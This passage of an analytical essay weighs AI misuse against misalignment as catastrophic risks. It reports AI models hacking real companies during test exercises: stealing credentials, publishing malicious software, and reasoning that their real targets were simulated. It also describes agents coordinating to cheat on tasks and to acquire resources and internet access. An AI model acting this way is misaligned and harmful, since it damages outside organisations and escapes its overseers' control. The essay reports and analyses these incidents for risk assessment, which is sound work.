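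Deaths give a different picture. At least seven of the 148 new incidents involve deaths, and none of those seven is a scam, although scams are the largest theme:

- ChatGPT allegedly helped a gunman plan a mass shooting at Florida State University.
- Someone reportedly asked ChatGPT how to dispose of a body before and after two doctoral students were killed in Florida.
- A man in Maine reportedly killed someone while in a delusional state in which his use of ChatGPT played a part.
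- A web developer in Montreal died by suicide after conversations in which OpenAI allegedly failed to intervene.
- A teenager in Texas died by suicide, allegedly in part because of an AI-generated video.
- A Tesla crashed into a Texas home, and the driver reportedly said that driver assistance was on.
- A US strike hit an Iranian primary school, reportedly with the involvement of an AI targeting system.

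The first two look like misuse, although a chatbot that helps a killer has also failed by not refusing. The suicide in Montreal and the crash look more like failures of the product. In the other three, it isn't clear from the reports how much was due to human intent and how much to the system. Most of these claims are allegations, and seven cases that editors happened to add in three months can't establish a trend. But they do show that the answer depends on what is counted. Misuse accounts for more incidents and more reported losses, but neither misuse nor failure clearly accounts for more of this small set of deaths.

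### When AI models entered real systems

The most important system failures of 2026 happened too recently to have much effect on these figures. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had hacked outside organizations. In August it found a fourth, from January, that it had missed in the first review. Meta and Google later confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

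Each of Anthropic's four incidents began when the company gave a model a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what three of the models did next.

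Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target but found a real company with the same name. It stole passwords and got into a database with several hundred rows of customer or business data, and it continued even though it recognized that the company was real.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program on PyPI, the public site where most people get Python software. The program was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used that company's stolen credentials to go further into its network. Early on, the model had reasoned that publishing the program would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the year on the computers was 2026.

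An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later identified the company as unrelated to the exercise and stopped.

In July Anthropic called these incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the models had been misinformed and arguably had reason to think the targets were simulated. In September it revised that view, and it now attributes the behavior to two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task.

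The change followed a more careful investigation. The first report had relied heavily on what the models wrote in their reasoning. For the second, researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of its attack and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the proof was unmistakable. Opus 4.7 was easier to stop, since hints that nobody had authorized the attack made it much less likely to proceed.

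The second classification is more convincing, at least for Mythos 5. It also reflects worse on Anthropic, which could have just blamed a badly configured test. But it uses "misalignment" more broadly than usual. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond the exercise, hid what it was doing or worked with other agents. The models pursued the aim they were given in ways nobody wanted. Someone who reserves "misalignment" for systems with their own aims could still call these incidents accidents.

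A separate incident makes it harder to blame the misconfiguration alone. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had given the model internet access on purpose.

Newer models behaved better when Anthropic imitated the exercise in a simulation. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of 150 runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates don't predict behavior in ordinary use, because the test was designed to provoke the models. The models also did harm only after concluding, correctly, that the situation was at least partly fake.

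### A theft with a human behind it

In September of the same year, Google described an attacker, apparently after money, who broke into an organization's cloud computers and then built a team of AI agents there. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the attacker needed only an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions. The agents collected thousands of passwords and other credentials in under six hours, and fixed technical problems on their own.

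The technical steps resemble those in Anthropic's incidents, but the causes divide differently:

| Case | Intent to harm | Human mistake | Fault in the AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential theft reported by Google | The attacker's | None needed | Perhaps weak safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | Internet left open; target had a real company's name | Attacked a company it knew was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | None | Internet left open | Explained away evidence that its targets were real |
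| Internal research model | None | Internet left open | Misread the evidence before stopping |
| Claude Mythos 5 in the British test | None | Internet access was deliberate | Took unauthorized actions |

The theft is misuse under any interpretation. The chatbot may have failed to refuse, but the agents did what their user wanted, and a perfectly obedient system would have done the same. Obedience also contributed to Anthropic's four incidents, because the models kept trying to win the exercise. Anthropic believes that sealed test environments would have prevented all four. A more cautious model probably would have too.

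Public records are likely to miss more cases like Anthropic's than cases like the theft. Stolen passwords are useful to a criminal only if somebody uses or sells them, which gives victims and investigators a chance to notice. What Anthropic's models took was of no use once the exercise was over. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked other* (2026) reports that the break-ins had gone undetected, and neither of the first two affected organizations Anthropic reached had noticed anything. The incidents became public because OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its files. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious, but outsiders can't run the same search at companies that have never looked.

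## Whether the ranking fits the most severe risks

No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so the record of incidents can't show which danger could do the most harm in the future. The other two standards for a well-calibrated ranking are expected future harm and how much harm another dollar would prevent. The main forecast that covers both dangers puts the expected harm from misuse slightly above that from misalignment, but the difference is smaller than the forecast's uncertainty. Whether another dollar would prevent more harm if spent on misuse or on misalignment depends mostly on costs that nobody seems to have estimated.

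### Forecasts by type of risk

Most forecasts of AI disaster don't divide the risk between misuse and misalignment. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, for example, specialists put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3 percent, and forecasters with a record of accurate predictions put it at about 0.4 percent.

Researchers can't separate the risk of misuse from the risk of failure by comparing answers to general and specific questions. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median AI researcher gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. When asked about the same outcome caused by people's inability to control AI, the median researcher said 10 percent. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Subtracting the second figure from the first to find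 the risk from misuse would give a negative number.

An older survey of AI safety and governance researchers, by Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett (2021), did separate the dangers. It asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say how it had probably happened. The respondents disagreed widely, and on average they spread their answers fairly evenly over the scenarios. Several scenarios described a loss of control and only one described deliberate misuse, so an even spread made loss of control more likely in total. As in the polls of the public, the result depends partly on how finely the survey divided each danger.

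The clearest forecast of misuse alone is about biology. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 top forecasters for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert said 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. That higher yearly risk adds up to about 7 percent over five years. Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but a test suggested that one model already had by April 2025. The panel didn't estimate the risk from misalignment, so its forecast can't show which risk is larger.

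In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, a single panel put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 21 percent for weapons and cyberattacks and about 17 percent for misalignment. The intervals around these estimates overlap, so the order of the two risks is uncertain.

The intervals also understate the uncertainty, because they measure how much the average would vary with a different set of experts, not whether experts are right. Saeri and colleagues describe their results as consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". If the estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten, a gap of 4 points means little. The panel also gave each of the 24 risks, including toxic content and unequal performance across groups, at least a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, even with new safeguards. This suggests that some experts were reluctant to write down very small numbers.

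### How bad a catastrophe would be

Expected harm depends on the size of a catastrophe as well as its probability. If every catastrophe killed 1 million people, the Delphi study's threshold for calling an event catastrophic, the expected death toll by 2030 would be 210,000 for weapons and cyberattacks and 170,000 for misalignment. The order would reverse if misalignment catastrophes killed 24 percent more people on average than the others.

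The study's top category has no upper limit, so the difference in size could be far greater than 24 percent. If 1 in 1,000 misalignment catastrophes killed everyone on Earth, those cases alone would add about 1.4 million expected deaths, several times the toll for misuse in the first calculation. The same arithmetic applies to an engineered disease. Which danger is worse in expectation may therefore depend on how often each would cause extinction, which the Delphi panel didn't estimate.

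Misalignment may be more likely than misuse to go that far. An epidemic tends to leave survivors in isolated places, and a terrorist group may not want to kill its own members. A misaligned system that had escaped human control could keep acting against the survivors or prevent them from ever regaining power. But such a system would have to be far more capable than one that could only cause a catastrophe, and it may not arrive within the forecast's five years.

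The Delphi study also counted purely financial disasters as catastrophes. If many experts had in mind cyberattacks that cause only financial losses, the expected number of deaths from misuse is lower than the example suggests.

### When low risk depends on limited ability

In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models as low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the evaluation group METR, agreed as a best guess. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk.

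The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions.

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged the risk from the models of summer 2025 to be "very low, but not fully negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 in spring 2026, though it found weaknesses in the argument. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that by August, Anthropic had raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low".

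A judgment based on models' limited ability becomes out of date as they improve. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the length of tasks, mostly in software, that models can complete half the time doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold in a year. A system would need such skills to escape human control, though having them doesn't mean it could. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but added that they may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

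If models' limited abilities no longer prevent a catastrophe, safety will depend on alignment and safeguards. Anthropic claims only that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model has a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about. It also lists the possibility that models' abilities and tendencies will change suddenly as they grow.

None of this shows that misalignment is clearly the greater risk. The risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons also got worse in Anthropic's report, after the company found that its filters had had an unnoticed gap for eleven months. According to ai.rud.is, neither danger was rated above "low". Anthropic's rating labels are too coarse to rank two risks that share the same one.

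### What another dollar would buy

The Delphi study gives half of what a government would need to compare the value of spending on each danger. It estimates how much "pragmatic mitigations" would reduce each risk, but not what they would cost. The costs in this table are invented for illustration:

| | Weapons and cyberattacks | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 21% | 17% |
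| Chance with pragmatic mitigations | 12% | 9% |
| Reduction | 9 points | 8 points |
| Illustrative cost | $30 billion | $20 billion |
| Reduction per $1 billion | 0.30 points | 0.40 points |

At these costs, reducing misalignment is the better investment even though misuse is the larger risk. If the costs were swapped, $1 billion would buy a reduction of 0.45 points for misuse and 0.27 for misalignment. The two reductions are almost the same size, so the comparison depends almost entirely on cost. Work on misalignment is the better investment whenever it costs less than about 89 percent as much as work on misuse.

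The cost of mitigation matters more here than the uncertainty in the forecast. The 95 percent interval for the risk from weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1 to 27.5 percent. If mitigations cut that risk by the same proportion anywhere in the interval, they would reduce it by about 6.5 to 12 percentage points. At $30 billion, that is 0.22 to 0.39 points per $1 billion, so even the top of the range is just below misalignment's 0.40, if the estimate for misalignment is right.

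Averages can mislead, though, because the cheapest and most effective measures usually come first. Suppose the first $10 billion spent on either danger buys 5 points, the next $20 billion on misuse buys 4 more, and the next $10 billion on misalignment buys 3 more. A government with $20 billion would get 7 points by spending it all on misuse, 8 by spending it all on misalignment, and 10 by splitting it equally. If other governments had already spent the first $10 billion on misuse, the next $1 billion would buy 0.2 points if spent on misuse and 0.5 if spent on misalignment. A ranking of fears can't replace this calculation because it doesn't show what others have already paid for.

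The 8-point reduction for misalignment may be optimistic. One panelist expected mitigations to reduce the risk "by a relatively small amount", and another thought the field had "no unified theory" of how AI systems come to have goals. The researchers also can't tell whether the larger reductions were for risks that are easier to reduce, risks that people are already reducing, or just risks that started high. The example also treats the two dangers as separate, though a real program might reduce both.

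### The case for putting misuse first

People who want to cause mass harm already exist, whereas nobody has found an AI system with a catastrophic aim of its own. Misuse also requires less of the AI system. A model that reliably explains how to grow and spread a virus could be enough for a terrorist group that has the motive, a laboratory and patience. A misaligned system would have to aim to cause that harm, hide its plans, and find some way to act in the physical world.

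Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had seen worrying results in trials of how much its models help with biology, and that it had "seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse our models for bioweapons". His statement is reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Amodei was defending Anthropic's record against a critic, and "potential" could cover anything from a serious plot to a curious student. Even so, this is more evidence than anyone has for catastrophic misalignment.

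Experts also think misuse is fairly easy to reduce, which strengthens this argument. In the Forecasting Research Institute's biology study, they estimated that safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders would cut the yearly risk of a major epidemic from 1.5 percent to 0.4 percent, almost back to where it was without AI.

This is a strong case for funding screening and filters, but a much weaker one for always putting misuse first. Once a country has both, the remaining risk may be hard to reduce at any price, and further spending could do more good elsewhere. Filters also offer no protection once users remove them from a capable open-weight model. The argument that misalignment requires more capable AI than misuse does applies to today's models, so it gets weaker as models improve.

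### The case that misalignment is underrated

There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI model would try to undermine human control, so a low estimate of the risk of losing control may reflect ignorance more than safety. Companies report how their models do on alignment tests, but the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra explains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on the tests. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months.

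Misuse gives more warning than failure because small attacks usually come before large ones, and defenders learn from each one what to fix. An AI system might behave well until it is able to take control, which would leave people no chance to try again. People may also underrate this danger because they wait for examples, and the only decisive example would come too late.

The events of 2026 have made some of this less hypothetical. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking a year since the book of that name, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) describe how groups of OpenAI's agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and to get resources and internet access. They say that agents began getting loose inside OpenAI in May and that the company didn't disclose it until late July. According to Cotra, the incidents and the speed of AI progress have persuaded some researchers and industry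 leaders that the risk is urgent enough to justify slowing development soon.

The argument is weakest where it infers that the risk is high because nobody can measure it. Ignorance should widen an estimate in both directions. It justifies spending money to learn more, which often costs little compared with the damage it could prevent, but it doesn't justify assuming the worst. The agents' behavior is better evidence, since it shows that models will break rules to finish a task and can work together while doing so, but it doesn't show that they would seek lasting control over people. OpenAI's staff stopped their agents, and METR's best guess after the incidents was still that the risk from Anthropic's models was low.

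The argument does establish that today's low rating for misalignment shouldn't reassure anyone for long. Alignment research takes years, and a government that waits until models are capable enough to be dangerous will have started too late. So someone could accept that misuse is the greater danger this year and still spend the next dollar on alignment research.

### What both sides leave out

The debate over misuse and misalignment leaves out some of the risks that the experts in the Delphi study thought hardest to reduce. They put the chance of catastrophe above 10 percent for five of the 24 risks, even with pragmatic mitigations, and at 9 percent for misalignment. The five were dangerous capabilities (12 percent), weapons and cyberattacks (12 percent), environmental harm (12 percent), inequality and unemployment (11 percent), and power centralization (11 percent). The last three are structural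 risks, which can arise without a criminal or a system with the wrong aims.

One panelist called power centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk" because the companies that build AI are also in the best position to profit from it. A safety team can't fix that with a better filter. Saeri and colleagues suggest competition policy, labor protections and rules on who governs AI.

These figures need caution too. Just 34 of the 272 experts claimed expertise in environmental harm, the fewest for any risk, and they may be unusually worried about it. Harm that builds up over decades is also hard to place in a five-year forecast. Some structural risks cause harm through misuse and misalignment. A race between companies is dangerous largely because it leads them to release models that criminals can exploit or that nobody has tested properly. Treating the race as a separate catastrophe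 would count the same deaths twice, but slowing it could reduce the risks of both misuse and misalignment.

Ordinary accidents deserve attention because there could be so many of them. Suppose people have a billion conversations a day with chatbots, one in 10 million includes dangerous medical advice, and one in 100 people who get that advice dies. That comes to about 365 deaths a year. These deaths are nearly certain, and a developer could probably prevent many of them cheaply. But the five-year total of about 1,800 is only about a hundredth of the expected deaths from either danger in the earlier example. Accidents would have to be far more common or more deadly to rank first by expected deaths.

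Accidents could be the greatest danger if AI systems ran things that millions of people depend on. The Delphi panel gave unreliable AI a 5 to 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe with mitigations, and a power grid can fail because its software mishandles a heat wave, without anyone intending harm. For most chatbots, though, the best argument for working on accidents is that the work is cheap and known to help, not that accidents are the greatest danger.

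### When one weakness serves both

Misuse and failure often share a cause, so it is often wrong to rank them as if each had its own. The ability to find unknown flaws in software can help a criminal break into systems or help an AI agent escape human control. A model that follows instructions on web pages can obey a thief, or it can misunderstand a harmless sentence and delete its user's files.

Making a dangerous model less likely to become widely available can reduce risk more than targeting either misuse or misalignment alone. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that such a model becomes widely available. If it does, there is a 20 percent chance that someone uses it to cause a catastrophe and a 10 percent chance that it causes one through misalignment. Leaving aside cases where both happen, misuse contributes 10 percentage points of risk and misalignment 5. Halving the chance of misuse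 reduces the total by 5 points, and halving the chance of misalignment reduces it by 2.5. Halving the chance that the model becomes widely available reduces it by 7.5. The benefit is the same whether an official budgets for that measure under misuse or misalignment.

Several existing safeguards protect against both misuse and misalignment. Software fixes and monitoring help against criminals and misaligned agents, and securing a model's weights keeps out thieves and makes it harder for the model to copy itself elsewhere.

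Other measures reduce one danger but increase the other. Training a model to do exactly what its user wants makes misalignment less likely, but a perfectly obedient model would also obey a terrorist. Training it to refuse some requests, or to judge its user's intentions, protects against the terrorist but gives the model more discretion. Keeping a powerful model inside the company keeps it away from criminals, but fewer outsiders can then discover what is wrong with it. Publishing the weights lets independent researchers study the model, but also lets anyone remove its safeguards.

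Tests for misuse have already caused harm through system failure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) notes that its models were running without their usual protections against hacking when they broke into real companies. Removing these protections is standard practice in cybersecurity tests, because testers can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to. To measure the danger of misuse, the company had to remove a defense against it, which left one defense fewer when the models attacked real targets. Such tests are still worth running, but they also risk a system failure, and a budget that lists them only under misuse will leave out that risk.

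### What happened after September 11

The American response to the September 11 attacks shows what can happen when a country reacts to a frightening, deliberate danger without comparing it with others. Many Americans drove instead of flying, although driving was much more dangerous. *Perception of Risk and Terrorism-Related Behavior Change* (Denovan, Dagnall and colleagues, 2017) cites an estimate that this led to 2,170 additional road deaths. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated about 1,500 in the first twelve months. The exact number depends on how much driving would have increased anyway, but on either estimate the switch to driving killed at least half as many people as the attacks, which killed nearly 3,000.

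Official warnings probably didn't help people compare terrorism with other risks. In Cato Unbound, the political scientist John Mueller quotes the Department of Homeland Security's 2002 announcement that terrorists could strike "at any place, at any time, and with virtually any weapon". He put an American's lifetime chance of being killed by an international terrorist at 1 in 75,000. The lifetime chance of dying in a road accident was roughly 1 in 100.

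Government spending followed a similar pattern. In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart calculated that the United States had spent over $1 trillion more on domestic security in the decade after the attacks than it otherwise would have. They estimated that the increase would have been justified only if it had prevented 1,667 attacks a year like the failed Times Square car bombing of 2010, or more than four a day. Defenders of the spending can reply that nobody sees the attacks that security deters, and that preventing a single nuclear attack would be worth more than preventing thousands of car bombings. But security could not plausibly have deterred four car bombings a day, so the case for the spending has to depend on preventing rare, enormous attacks.

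The comparison is useful because the case for spending on AI misuse also depends on rare, enormous attacks. Anyone assessing a new program can ask how many attacks, and of what size, it would have to prevent to be worth its cost. They can also ask whether the precaution would cause harm of its own, as the extra driving did. A hospital that bans an accurate diagnostic system because hackers might attack it could lose more patients to missed diagnoses than it would have lost to hackers.

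The analogy fails in other respects. Researchers had decades of figures on terrorism and road deaths, so they could say that Americans overreacted to terrorism. There are no such figures for AI-assisted pandemics or for loss of control, so nobody can show that governments are spending too much on the first compared with the second. AI's ability to do long software tasks is also growing tenfold in a year, which terrorists' abilities didn't, and past attacks are a poor guide to a danger that changes so fast. Finally, airport screening doesn't make roads safer, but repairing software to protect it from criminals also protects it from a misaligned agent, so a government that feared the wrong danger would not have wasted all the money it spent on repairs.
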